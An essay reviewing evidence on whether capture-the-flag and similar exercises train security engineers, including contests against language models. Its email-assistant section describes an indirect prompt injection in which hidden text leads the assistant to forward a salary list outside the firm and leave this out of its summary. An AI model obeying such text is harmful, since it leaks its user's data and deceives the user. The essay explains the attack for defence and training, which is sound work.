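# Building skill in AI security engineering through realistic hands-on exercises

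## The exercises, the work they train for, and what would count as evidence

AI security engineering is the work of finding and fixing flaws that let attackers misuse systems built on AI models. Much of it now concerns AI agents, which are language models that use tools to do things like send email, edit files or browse the web. People learn the work from courses, from colleagues, and by practising on deliberately vulnerable systems. The last method comes from ordinary computer security, where contests and simulations have been part of training for about thirty years. Universities, armed forces and employers all use them.

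### The main kinds of exercise

The best-known kind of exercise is capture-the-flag, or CTF. The player exploits a flaw that the organisers deliberately put into a system and obtains a secret string, the flag, which proves that the attack worked. A program compares the submitted string with the correct one, so scoring needs no judge.

In a jeopardy contest, the organisers publish a board of separate puzzles sorted by topic, such as cryptography or web security. Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026), in *Poster*, look back on twenty years of ENOFLAG, a contest team at the Technical University of Berlin. They describe a typical jeopardy event as lasting 24 to 48 hours, with at least five puzzles of increasing difficulty in each topic.

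In an attack-defence contest, each team receives an identical virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that runs around eight vulnerable programs. Over about eight hours, each team must find the flaws, patch its own copy and exploit the other teams' copies. The organisers place new flags every round, so an attack must work repeatedly to keep earning points.

Teams also lose points for a patch that breaks the program. *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014) explains how the contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, enforces this. In its example, the flag is a user's status message on a small social network. An automatic checker logs in with the correct password, sets a new status and reads it back, as a legitimate user would. Attackers have to read the status without the password. A team fails the check if it shuts its service down or blocks too much.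 It cannot let only the checker through, because the organisers disguise the checker's traffic as that of rival teams. All this takes work to set up, and in 2014 only 8 of the top 50 contests on the main listing site used the live format.

A cyber range is a simulated network or system in which people practise attack or defence over many steps. An attacker might break into one machine, find a password there and use it to reach the next. The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States applies the same principle to defence. Lyu, Dotson and colleagues describe it in *CTF for education*. Student teams run the network of a simulated small company while volunteers attack it, and they earn points for keeping services available, responding to intrusions and still meeting the needs of the business. Lyu, Dotson and colleagues criticise jeopardy puzzles because each one comes without a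 system around it, so the player never practises searching a live environment for the weak spot. This criticism is reasonable, but they based it on a comparison of publications and contest websites and did not measure what players learned.

The last kind is the build-break-fix contest, in which teams write a program, attack each other's programs and repair their own. Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, ran three of these in 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in all. Each phase lasted about two weeks. Builders first wrote software to a published specification, for instance a bank and a cash machine that must communicate safely over a network the attacker controls. Breakers then read the submitted source code and wrote test cases that demonstrated defects. A security flaw earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug, and teams that reported the same defect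 had to split its points, which rewarded finding flaws that others missed. In the final phase the builders made repairs, and if one repair resolved several reports, those reports counted as one. The builders had made the flaws by mistake, so the organisers could not say how many there were.

### From hacker conferences to language models

*Shell We Play A Game?* (Trickel, Disperati and colleagues, 2017) dates the first security contest to 1996, at the hacker conference DEF CON. Players attacked purpose-written programs on a single machine and had nothing of their own to defend; the attack-defence format came later. Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupe also credit DEF CON with the jeopardy board and the qualifying round, but they wrote that in a bid to run its contest, so they had reason to overstate its role.

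The National Security Agency has tested the defensive skills of cadets at the US service academies since 2001. According to NSA (2018), its own professionals played the attackers until 2018, when teams of four cadets began to attack as well as defend, and to compete directly with the other academies. The exercise also included a tabletop session on law and policy. It has since grown into a year-round training programme that ends in a three-day competition (NSA, *What is the NCX Mission?*).

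Universities adopted contests at about the same time. The Santa Barbara contest drew 7 teams in 2003 and 123 in 2013, and Trickel and colleagues later hosted a 24-hour event for 317 teams. ENOFLAG began in 2006 because a conference in Berlin wanted local players and the city had no team. The organisers recruited students from two lecture courses. ENOFLAG's university now runs a project course in which students write the vulnerable programs for a yearly public contest. By 2014 the uses had spread further. The programme of a USENIX summit that year listed talks on PicoCTF, a contest for high school students, and microCorruption, a set of security games for choosing job candidates.

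Contests against language models followed in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes one of them, HackAPrompt, which collected 600,000 prompts from about 2,800 people in more than 50 countries. Each of its ten challenges had a fixed set of instructions into which the player could insert any text. In the first, the instructions told the model to translate the player's text into Spanish, and the player had to make the model produce something else.

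*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that borrowed more from the older ones. The flag was a secret string in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Teams first wrote defences to keep the model from revealing the string, then attacked each other's defences. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences, after checking that the model still answered ordinary questions. A model that refused everything would have failed this check, much like a service that a team has switched off. Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. Later contests moved on to agents. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes one built around a simulated email assistant. AI agents now also take part as players, and Schneider and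 colleagues think a team without them has little chance of winning.

### An email assistant and a hostile message

Suppose Dana works at a small firm and uses an email assistant made up of a language model and three tools. One tool reads Dana's mailbox, one searches the company's files, and one sends messages from Dana's address. A tool is a function outside the model, which the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Permissions determine what each tool may do. Here, the search tool can open every file that Dana can open, and the sending tool can send to any address.

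Dana asks the assistant to summarize the new mail, and the reading tool returns five messages. One looks like a routine note from a supplier about delivery dates, but the sender has added a paragraph in white text on a white background. It tells the assistant to find the current salary list, forward it to an outside address and leave this out of the summary. The model receives Dana's request and all five messages as one stretch of text, and it has no dependable way to distinguish its user's words from a stranger's. It uses the search tool to find the list and the sending tool to forward it, then gives Dana a summary that doesn't mention the hidden instructions or the forwarded list.

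The damage came from combining a model that acts on text from outsiders, a search tool with wide access and a sending tool that can send to anyone. The attacker never broke into a computer or guessed a password, and every tool worked as its programmers intended.

This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types to the model, as the HackAPrompt players did, and indirect when the text is hidden in data that the agent reads, as in the supplier's note. Real products have had the same weakness. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite CVE-2025-32711, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which Microsoft issued for an indirect injection that arrived by email.

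Three jobs follow from the case, and each calls for somewhat different skills. An engineer can attack a test copy of the assistant to learn what an attacker could do. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 12 of 400 hostile messages get a file out, the rate is 3%. Even a rate this low can leave the file exposed, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who sends a hundred messages has about a 95% chance of getting the file.

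Hardening means changing the system so that attacks fail or do less damage while it still does its job. Dana's firm could hold every message to an outside address until Dana approves it, limit the search tool to the project at hand, or screen incoming mail for suspicious text. The approval step works even when the model has already followed the injected instructions, but if it interrupts Dana forty times a day, Dana will start clicking yes without reading. Removing the sending tool would stop the leak completely, but the assistant could no longer do much of what Dana wanted it for.

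Auditing means inspecting a system to find and report its flaws without knowing beforehand whether it has any. An auditor who receives the assistant has to decide where to look, how long to keep looking, and whether some odd behaviour is a flaw at all. CTF players face much less of this because they know that a flag exists. If they haven't found it, they haven't searched far enough, whereas an auditor who finds nothing may have missed a flaw or there may be none.

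That difference is one part of realism, which is how closely an exercise matches the real work in its target, noise, stakes and uncertainty. In Dana's case, the target is a working assistant with real tools, the noise is the thousands of harmless messages around the hostile one, and the stakes are a leaked salary list.

### Four levels of evidence

Suppose the firm trains its engineers on a practice copy of the assistant and wants to know whether the training worked. The evidence can come at four levels:

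1. Reaction: the trainees liked the exercise, or feel more confident.
2. Test: they score better on a test of knowledge or technique.
3. Simulation: they do better on a practice system.
4. Work: they find or prevent more flaws in real systems.

Participants' reactions are the easiest evidence to collect. Schneider and colleagues report that their students call CTF-style teaching fun and effective. Students can judge whether they had fun, but they can only guess how the teaching will affect their future performance. Organisers' impressions are not much stronger evidence. Trickel and colleagues say that attack-defence contests build skills faster than other formats, based largely on their own years of running and playing in them. Vigna and colleagues argue that most of the learning happens in the months of preparation before a contest, and cite a survey in which half the respondents had built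 their own tools for the event. The survey is good evidence of effort, but not of how much the respondents improved at security work.

A test is better evidence of skill, since it records what someone can do. Still, an engineer could define indirect prompt injection correctly on a written test and never think to check whether the text of calendar invitations also reaches the model.

Simulations require participants to act, and they produce plenty of data. In the build-break-fix contests, teams that had also qualified as builders found significantly more security bugs in other people's code. But the teams chose whether to build, and abler teams may have done well at both, so the result doesn't establish that building teaches people to find bugs. The same caution applies to any programme that reports high scores among its graduates without a comparable group who did not take part.

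High scores can still be useful for hiring. A firm that hires through security games needs its scores to have predictive validity, meaning that they forecast later performance well. If high scorers go on to find more real flaws, the game is a good filter, even if playing it taught them nothing. A training programme has to show that the practice itself improved performance.

Performance at work is the hardest level to measure. Nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains, so the share an engineer found is unknown. An engineer who maintains a badly built product will report more flaws than an equally good colleague with a well-built one. Counting reported flaws also misses the ones an engineer prevented.

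Transfer means applying what someone learned in an exercise to a different task, especially one on real systems. (Writers on prompt injection also use the word for an attack that works on a system other than its original target.) Transfer is near when the new task resembles the old one. An engineer from Dana's firm needs only near transfer to move from the practice assistant to another email product where the hostile text sits in an attachment. Transfer is far when the tasks have little in common on the surface. The same engineer would need far transfer to review a coding agent whose flaw is a password that opens too many databases, because the two cases share only the habit of asking what an agent may do once someone has misled it. There is no sharp border between near and far transfer, but a trainee who does well on a second simulation by the same organisers has shown near transfer at most.

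Only results at the fourth level can directly show whether hands-on practice produces people who find real flaws. Using results from the other three levels requires a further assumption, such as that skill on a practice assistant carries over to a live one, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

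## Judging the evidence that practice produces people who find real flaws

Security experts often say they learned their trade from hacking exercises, and companies that pay outsiders to report flaws send beginners to the same exercises. This is the most common reason for believing that practice works. The testimony is about performance at work, the fourth level of evidence, but it comes from people judging their own past, so it is not much stronger than the reactions at the first level.

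### What experts and former players report

In interviews published in 2018, hackers and software testers described how they look for flaws. Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the study, found that experts and non-experts follow the same process but differ in the variety of security problems they have already met, which guides where they look. Votipka, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a Field Study on the Impact of Hacking Competitions*, summarised the interviews as showing that non-experts lack experience and that experts learn through CTFs.

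This is a plausible account of how practice could help. A player may see dozens of kinds of flaw in a year of contests, while someone on the job may keep seeing the same few. But the interviews are subject to survivorship bias, because they included only people who had stayed in the field and missed anyone who played for a year, learned little and changed careers. They are also subject to self-selection, because able and curious people are more likely to play. Together, these biases can make an exercise look very effective even if it is useless.

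Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 computing students love taking things apart. Of these, 80% play CTFs and 20% become experts at finding flaws. Of the other 800, 20% play and 2.5% become experts. Suppose also that playing has no effect on who becomes an expert. There are then 60 experts, 36 of whom played. About 11% of players become experts (36 of 320), against 3.5% of non-players (24 of 680), so playing seems to triple a student's chances of becoming an expert. An interviewer who talks only to experts also misses the 284 players who didn't become experts.

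There is some evidence that this kind of sorting happens. In *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition*, Wee, Bashir and Memon cite a study of the National Cyber League, an American contest, that found competing increased the interest of people who already had the skills. They also cite their own earlier research on 588 former players of CSAW, a yearly contest at New York University, which found that players with more confidence and stronger investigative interests were more likely to plan a career in security.

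Wee and colleagues' later survey of CSAW players, from 2016, is the best evidence here on careers. Of the 195 people who gave usable answers, 88 (45%) worked in security. On average, respondents gave 4.30 out of 5 to the statement that the skills they had learned were useful, and 3.59 to the statement that contests had been a major factor in their career decisions. Wee and colleagues did not survey similar students who had never played, so nobody can say how many of the 88 would have gone into security anyway. They also acknowledge that people with bad experiences were less likely to respond. They asked the 88 how satisfied they were with their jobs and how well they fitted in, but not how many flaws they had found.

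The players' opinions are a poor guide even to their own contest results. Wee and colleagues found no significant relationship between a player's score and how effective the player thought contests were. Players who were more confident in security tasks tended to score higher, but the correlation was 0.24, so confidence accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

### Classroom comparisons

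Tests give firmer evidence, because teachers can compare students who practised in different ways. Cole (2022), in *Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises*, made such a comparison in an undergraduate introduction to computer security. The traditional exercises gave step-by-step instructions and asked for snapshots of progress. The CTF-style exercises let students find their own way to the solution and ended with a token that proved they had succeeded. In a survey after the assignments, students reported significantly more motivation from the CTF-style exercises, but their scores on the exam questions that went with each type of exercise showed no significant difference.

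Cole concludes that the CTF style motivates students without reducing how much they learn. That is reasonable, but both kinds of exercise were hands-on, so the comparison can't show whether practice beats a lecture. Finding "no significant difference" in one class also doesn't mean that the two kinds work equally well. An experiment with 30 students in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average student and one who does better than 77% of the class. Most changes in teaching have smaller effects.

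Windsor and VanDerPol (2022), in *Using a CTF Activity to Teach Cloud and Web Security*, got a similar result with a task closer to real work. They added a contest about badly configured cloud services to an existing course, hoping players would then protect their own applications. Students liked it, but players did about as well as their peers on test questions about web security and at securing a web application they were building for the course. Windsor and VanDerPol suggest matching the contest more closely to the aims of the course. That seems right, since someone who has learned to break into a badly configured cloud account hasn't necessarily learned to configure one securely.

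In *Effectiveness of CTF education*, Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues (2022) examined whether players learned during a contest. They ran the same three-day jeopardy event twice in the Netherlands, once as a national school competition and once for computer science students at a university of applied sciences. Each day had one quiz question and one challenge in each of six topics. They aimed to keep the difficulty about the same from day to day, so players who were learning should have solved more by the end. The 36 players who agreed to share their data solved more on the first day than on the third, and only two did better on the third day than on the second.

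Three days is short, and tired players may have stopped trying, so this is weak evidence that contests fail to teach. It's more useful as a check on self-reports. Some self-described beginners did as well as players who called themselves average, and some of the average players beat people who called themselves experienced. Enthusiasm for CTFs wasn't associated with high scores either.

Flag counts measure some real ability. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) reports a finding by Chothia and Novakovic that the number of flags students captured correlated highly with their marks for written work. Good students probably do well at both, so the correlation supports grading with flags more than teaching with them.

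### How weak results turn into strong claims

Some writers claim much more than these results support. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of contests in schools, concludes that CTF skills transfer to professional settings. One figure it cites is an average success rate above 70% in a multi-session programme, but this is the rate at which students solved the CTF tasks, and nobody had followed them into a workplace.

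The newsletter Rigorous AppSec, written by a manager of security testers, reviews the three main studies Wikipedia cites for the claim that CTFs are effective. Two contain no results. The third tested ten undergraduates before and after an exercise, with no comparison group. It measured practical skill by asking for written explanations of terms such as port scanning (checking what network services a computer offers). It also reported that 47.6% of participants were in their third year of study, which is impossible with ten people. The students reported spending a median of 20 hours on the exercise, and the manager objects that they may have learned mostly from manuals and videos in that time.

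This last objection matters less than it seems to. If a student spent 20 hours with the manuals because of the contest, the contest deserves some credit for what the student learned, and Cole's result on motivation makes it quite likely that the contest was the reason. The newsletter would compare a contest with the same number of hours of assigned reading and practice on ordinary systems. That is the right comparison for an employer with a fixed amount of paid training time, and it may well favour the assigned work. The newsletter argues from research on teaching in general that beginners learn complex skills faster with close guidance, and that this advantage shrinks as they become experts. A CTF gives a beginner little guidance, and often no feedback beyond whether the flag was right.

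Rigorous AppSec also claims, too strongly, that no study has ever used an objective measure of technical skill. Windsor and VanDerPol had students secure a working application, and in the Dropbox study discussed next, developers searched real code for known flaws.

Research on gamified security training, which adds points, badges and leaderboards to ordinary lessons, has similar problems. In *Gamified Cybersecurity Initiatives*, Gwenhure and Nam (2025) narrowed 114 publications to 12 studies, mostly about making staff or students more aware of phishing, weak passwords and careless handling of data. They left out simulations and complete games, so their findings apply to CTFs only by analogy.

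Three of the 12 studies had a control group. One of these lasted four weeks, and the other two gave no duration. Across all 12, five did not report how long the training lasted, and the other seven ranged from a three-minute session to a month. Gwenhure and Nam worry mainly about the novelty effect, a temporary rise in interest or performance when something is new, which they say generally lasts two to four weeks. None of the three controlled studies can therefore show a benefit that outlasts the novelty, and neither can a company that surveys its engineers the day after a contest.

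Gwenhure and Nam write that gamified training did better than the alternatives across all 12 studies, but four of those studies had neither a control group nor a test beforehand, so they had nothing to compare their results with. For a study of beginners in Iran, Gwenhure and Nam also give 83% in one place as the share of users willing to use the system again, and in another as the share whose skills measurably improved. Both results may have been 83%, but they seem to have mistaken users' willingness for a measured improvement in skill.

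Several of the studies also found that leaderboards discourage people who keep ranking near the bottom. If those people leave, the average score of the remaining players goes up even if nobody has learned anything.

### The Dropbox pilot

The most direct evidence about effects on work comes from a pilot at Dropbox. Votipka and colleagues studied whether a one-week capture-the-flag (CTF) contest held by the company helped developers prevent and recognise security problems. They collected diaries from developers, gave some players a skills test and looked at what happened in the company's code.

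For the diaries, developers filled in a ten-minute survey twice a week for six weeks. Each time, they described which issues they had considered in a recent code change, why, and what they had done about them. The questions weren't specifically about security, which avoided prompting people to think about it. All Dropbox developers could take part, whether or not they had played. Of the 28 participants, 12 had played. They returned 169 surveys, about half of the 336 possible.

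Of the changes, 124 affected what the software did. Developers had considered security in 17 of these, which was 19% of the players' changes and 13% of everyone else's. Votipka and colleagues take this to mean that players considered security more often, but the counts must be small. If the percentages are simple shares of changes, players considered security in either 3 of 16 changes, against 14 of 108 for everyone else, or 4 of 21, against 13 of 103.

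With either split, the gap would almost disappear if one player had ignored security one more time. Players would also have described fewer than two changes each, compared with more than six for non-players, so one conscientious player could account for the whole difference.

The diaries also contain hints about how a contest might help. Everyone thought about errors in a program's logic, but players also considered kinds of flaw that had come up in the contest and don't affect a feature's normal working. They were more likely to reason from what a hacker might do, and they went outside their own teams for help. This fits Votipka's finding that experts differ from others mainly in the variety of problems they have seen. The benefit may be limited, though, because the extra flaws that players considered were kinds they had practised on.

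Only players could take the skills test, and seven did, spending an hour on it before the contest and an hour after. In one part, they looked for flaws in a copy of Dropbox's code in which the researchers knew of four. In the other, they wrote a secure program. Scores rose by 1.36 points on average, and players who did better than average in the contest also improved more than average.

Searching a company's own code for flaws is close to what an auditor does, so the test was much more realistic than an exam question. But the result is hard to interpret. Only people who had entered the contest took the test, so some of the gain may have come from taking that kind of test a second time. Strong developers might also score well in the contest and improve more on the test without one causing the other. One person got a perfect score both times, so the test could not show whether that person had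 learned anything.

Votipka and colleagues also compared how many people in each group had changes to the company's code flagged. One of the 18 players did, versus 2 of the 17 others. Each person counted only once, even though a developer who wrote ten times as much code had many more chances of being flagged. The two groups total 35 people, but the diary study had 28, and the published slides include no explanation for the other seven.

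Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce this difference. It assumes that the contest had no effect and that three of the 35 people would have flagged code anyway. There are 6,545 ways to choose three people from 35, and 2,448 of them give the Dropbox result of one player and two non-players. A two-sided test also counts every outcome that is no more likely than the observed one, which adds the 680 ways to choose three non-players and the 816 ways to choose three players. The total is 3,944 of 6,545, which gives a p-value of 0.60. If the contest had no effect, a result at least this unusual would still occur about six times in ten.

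The sample was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Even if none of the players had had flagged code, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if at least four of the 17 others had. The same test gives a p-value just under 0.5 for the diary result with either possible split, and even that overstates the evidence, because the test treats several changes by one developer as independent.

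Four players also alerted Dropbox's security team to a potential vulnerability. This result is the closest to the goal of a training programme because it concerns possible flaws in real systems. But the slides don't include a comparable number for non-players or the number of reports that were correct. A company contest may also teach developers whom to contact, in which case the reports would be due more to knowing the security team than to being better at finding flaws. That would still benefit the company, but it could probably get the same benefit for less money by introducing the security team at a staff meeting.

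The researchers called the Dropbox study a pilot, noted its small sample and planned to fix problems with the method in later rounds. Votipka's dissertation, two years later, reviews online hacking exercises and includes a questionnaire about developers' confidence in writing secure software, but it doesn't include a larger version of the Dropbox study. In 2026, Lyu and colleagues still listed a quantitative comparison of CTF formats as future work.

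Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, could supply better data. Their records show who reported what and when, so a researcher could match them with contest results and compare people whose reporting records were similar until some of them began to compete. Comparing players with non-players at a single moment would repeat the problem of the 1,000 students. Even the better comparison is imperfect, since the same burst of interest might lead someone both to enter contests and to start looking for bugs.

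### The case for contests

Defenders of CTF contests argue that they teach things ordinary courses leave out. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) concludes that the skills transfer directly to defending real systems, because many challenges recreate real vulnerabilities. A researcher finds a flaw in a live product, then rebuilds it in an isolated environment so that others can learn by exploiting it.

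The argument comes without measurements, but it is a good reason to expect near transfer, because a player who has exploited a mistake once should be quicker to recognise it in another program. It is a weaker reason to expect that player to find the mistake among a million lines of somebody else's code, because an exercise that rebuilds the flaw on its own removes most of the search.

The other claimed benefits have uneven support:

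- **Persistence.** Meinsma and colleagues believe that CTFs reward an attitude of not giving up, which would help anyone who hunts for flaws. Cole's students were more motivated by the CTF style, which is decent evidence that people will work harder during a course. None of these studies shows that they go on working harder afterwards.
- **Tools.** *Beyond the Flag* cites a programme in which high school students with no security experience learned to capture live network traffic with Wireshark, a standard program for the purpose. Beginners are unlikely to pick that up by chance in the same few weeks, so the teaching probably worked. A guided lab might have taught it just as well.
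- **Community.** The Dropbox players looked for help outside their own teams, and four of them contacted the security team. In the CSAW survey, players rated meeting like-minded people well below solving problems and improving their skills as a reason to take part.
- **Recruitment.** Almost half of the CSAW respondents worked in security, and finalists were somewhat more likely than others to say that contests had influenced their careers. This makes contests a sensible place to look for candidates. The survey did not test whether their scores have predictive validity.

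This evidence justifies using such exercises as one part of a programme, but not treating a high score as proof that a trainee can audit a live product alone, or cutting back on code review because the developers have been through a contest. Beginners probably need instruction first, with the exercise as practice. A contest makes most sense where motivation is the main obstacle, or where trainees have seen too few kinds of flaw. If trainees are already keen and the hours are fixed, guided work on the company's own systems may be a better use of the time, though none of these studies has compared the two directly.

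### How far this carries over to AI agents

All of these studies concern ordinary software or general security awareness. The contests against language models, such as HackAPrompt and LLMail-Inject, were set up to collect attacks and test defences, not to measure how much the players learned. A claim that these contests produce better engineers therefore relies on the older evidence and on the assumption that learning to secure agents works in much the same way.

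Part of that assumption is reasonable. If experts do better because they have worked on a greater variety of problems, people who will work on agents need to practice on the problems that agents have. In a web contest, they won't encounter a supplier's email that makes an assistant forward a salary list. The Dropbox diaries also support this, since players thought of the kinds of flaw that the contest had covered. The habit of asking what an attacker would do may carry over more widely, but the evidence for that is a handful of diary entries.

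Practice on agents can also be more realistic than many older exercises, because a firm can often copy its own assistant, with the same model, tools and permissions, and let trainees attack the copy. That copy is much closer to the live system than a puzzle is to a company's code. But the model may change within months, and wording that fooled the old one may not work on the new one, so trainees who learned only the wording would have to start again. Learning to trace which files a misled assistant can open, and where it can send them, would give trainees a method they could use on the new version too.

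## Choosing how realistic an exercise should be

A firm that can copy its own email assistant could give new trainees the whole copy, with thousands of messages, every tool connected and no hints, or a short puzzle with one flaw in it. Most existing exercises are closer to the puzzle. The evidence suggests that beginners should start with puzzles, but that anyone who will inspect real systems has to move on to much messier exercises.

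### What a puzzle leaves out

A CTF player knows there is a flaw to find and usually has a good idea what kind it is, because the organisers have filed the puzzle under a topic. The program is often small enough to read in one sitting. The player never has to persuade anyone that some odd behaviour is a problem. The work ends when the player submits the flag, so the player doesn't have to decide which of several flaws to fix first, write a report that the system's owner can act on, or make a repair that leaves the product working.

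CTF puzzles also cover a narrow range of topics. Švábenský and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges*, searched 15,963 written solutions to CTF puzzles for keywords from a curriculum written by security experts. Data security, which includes cryptography, made up 27.6% of the matched content. Human security, which includes social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker), made up 8.2%, and the effects of security on society made up 3%. About 99% of the solutions came from contests made of separate puzzles.

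These figures are rough because only 54% of the solutions contained any of the keywords, and mentioning a topic doesn't mean a player learned it. Still, the gap is large, and it matters for agents. The hidden paragraph in the supplier's email is closer to social engineering than to a weak cipher, so an engineer could solve many of these puzzles without encountering anything like it.

A contest can be much closer to the job. *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (Meyers, Almassari et al., 2022) studies the 2019 final of an American student contest in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to report its flaws. Ten teams that had won regional rounds spent 13 hours over two days on the network of a fictional bank. It had 28 machines to examine, including a website, databases and the computers of three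 branches. The organisers, many of them professional testers, used real commercial and open-source software where they could. They left some of the evidence outside the network, with a password on Reddit and a private key on GitHub. Each team had to document its findings and recommend fixes.

The ten teams found 37 different flaws and reported them 98 times in total. The best team found 18 and the weakest found 4. All ten teams found the same two flaws, while 16 flaws appeared in only one team's report. A bank that hired the best team would therefore have received a report that missed more than half of the known flaws. The researchers didn't know how many flaws the organisers had planted, so the best team probably found an even smaller share of the total.

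Some of the spread between teams may come from reporting, since a team got no credit for a flaw it noticed but left out. But leaving flaws out of a report is a problem at work too. The teams differed greatly in how well they searched and reported combined, and a puzzle that gives everyone the same single flaw provides no practice in searching widely or writing up what they find.

The contest was still easier than a real intrusion because teams started inside the network and did not need to avoid detection. Leaving out those difficulties would be a serious flaw in an exercise about criminal attacks, but professional testers often work under the same conditions.

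### Why organisers keep exercises simple

Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek (2021), in *HackEd*, studied how online hacking exercises deal with realism. They identified 45 popular public exercises with a stated educational goal, then reviewed 31: the most visited, a random selection of the others, and one attack-defence contest added deliberately. They completed 313 challenges and checked each exercise against 30 features that research on learning recommends, such as building on what students already know, giving feedback and explaining when a technique applies. Fifteen organisers responded to the reviews, 13 of them in interviews.

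Only 9 of the 31 exercises had any programs on the scale of real ones. Ten organisers said they avoided realism to keep students' attention on the concept, and six said they wanted the exercise to be fun. The organisers of Google's contest said that exploring a large system is part of real testing, but in a contest it can depend on luck or take most of a weekend.

These organisers were trying to limit extraneous load, the effort a task demands that is unrelated to the lesson. In 11 exercises, for example, students had to work out how to run a program built for a different operating system. Others removed such obstacles by putting the tools in a web browser or on a server students could log in to.

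However, some of this effort is part of the job. In the build-break-fix contests, teams must write a medium-sized program, including features unrelated to security, which the organiser defended as part of building a real system. Whether a task is extraneous depends on the lesson. Sorting through harmless email distracts someone learning what prompt injection is, but it is the main skill for someone learning to investigate a leak.

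The exercises had other shortcomings besides a lack of realism. Thirty of the 31 taught how to use a technique, but only six explained when to use it elsewhere and five explained why. Eighteen did not clearly group challenges on related ideas. In 19, the only direct feedback was whether the flag was right, so a typing mistake looked the same as a wrong solution. Nine organisers said they had not considered how to help students reflect on what they had learned. Very few exercises asked students to write secure code, a topic covered in a later section.

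Votipka and colleagues suggest asking students to explain why a solution worked and to predict the result of an attack before running it. Adding these questions would take almost no work, even for a very simple puzzle. For example, a trainee who has just watched the assistant leak the salary list could be asked to predict what would happen if the search tool could open only the current project's files. A trainee who had copied a working attack without understanding the role of permissions would struggle to answer. Understanding that role would also let them apply the same reasoning to a different agent.

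The review records only whether a feature exists, not how good it is or whether students learn from it, and most of the support for the 30 features comes from subjects other than security. The count of nine realistic exercises may also be low, because the reviewers mostly chose easier challenges and three organisers pointed out realistic ones that the reviewers had missed. But the organisers generally agreed that realistic challenges were rare, so the average student would seldom encounter one.

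### How beginners get stuck on simple programs

A simplified exercise can still be hard. In *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) watched 37 beginners try to break into small programs by exploiting errors in how the programs handled memory or numbers. All could read the programming language, but most had never solved a challenge of this kind. They received the source code, a warm-up exercise and a sheet listing every command they would need, and the researchers had switched off the computer's usual defences. Each beginner had an hour per program, and 14 came back for a second one, making 51 attempts in all.

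The interviewer gave a hint every ten minutes:

1. At 10 minutes, the name of the flaw.
2. At 20 minutes, its location in the program.
3. At 30 minutes, a general strategy for the solution.
4. At 40 minutes, the specific first steps.
5. At 50 minutes, detailed help with whatever the beginner was stuck on.

Even with all this help, the beginners solved only 21 of the 51 programs (41%). All but one of the attempts reached the final step.

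Thirty beginners could not identify the flaw until they got a hint. They could search the web freely but didn't know what to search for. One had learned in class to avoid an unsafe function but had never learned how an attacker would use it. Others searched repeatedly without a clear aim. On 163 occasions someone looked at a page of search results without opening any, and this answered their question only 36% of the time.

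Finding the right page often didn't help either. Of the 25 beginners who showed frustration, 21 did so while trying to apply what they had read about an attack to their own program. Two of them opened the same page of step-by-step instructions. One returned to it nine times and used it to finish the step. The other saw that it was relevant but couldn't run the tool it mentioned, because the page didn't explain how, and eventually started searching again from scratch.

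Mattei and colleagues counted 358 mistakes of the four most common kinds. Of these, 271 (76%) came in the last two steps, when the beginners were working out where to put a memory address in their input and then delivering it. These steps are much the same for each flaw of this kind. Many of the beginners knew roughly what they wanted to do, but 33 did not know how to type the address in a form the program would accept, and 24 forgot that the computer stores its bytes in reverse order. Eight had an attack that worked on their own copy but could not get it to work on the remote one.

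This suggests that exercise designers should help early with the technical mechanics and hold back help with the central idea. Mattei and colleagues similarly recommend giving hints about basic technical obstacles and building in the small conversion tools that beginners otherwise look for online.

The study does not show that the hint schedule teaches anything, because every participant got the same schedule and nobody tested them afterwards on a new program. Solving a challenge is also weak evidence of learning, since one participant got a chatbot to solve one and then could not explain why the solution worked.

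Giving hints on a fixed timer also interrupts trainees who are making progress and keeps those who are lost waiting. Mattei and colleagues noticed two signs that someone was stuck: a rapid run of commands or searches with no clear purpose, and a long silence with no new ideas. They suggest that organisers watch for both. Because a long silence could also mean that the trainee is taking a break, the system should ask before giving a hint.

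### What simulators in other professions suggest

Medical researchers have often compared realistic training simulators with simple ones. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) reviewed 24 such comparisons, covering listening to the heart and lungs, surgical technique, and complex tasks such as resuscitation. Both kinds of simulator improved performance more than no training did. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the realistic kind, and the average differences between the two were only 1% to 2%.

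More recent findings are mostly similar. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* pooled trials that compared simulation with traditional teaching. Realistic virtual-reality simulators improved surgical skill scores by 0.89 standard deviations and simple box trainers by 0.71. The difference favours realism, but chance could easily have produced it (*p* = 0.28), and the two figures come from different sets of trials.

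The result does not seem limited to novices. *Training and assessment of skills in neuraxial space access*, a review of how doctors learn to place needles near the spinal cord, includes a randomised trial in which anaesthesiologists who practised on simple mannequins did as well as those who practised on realistic ones.

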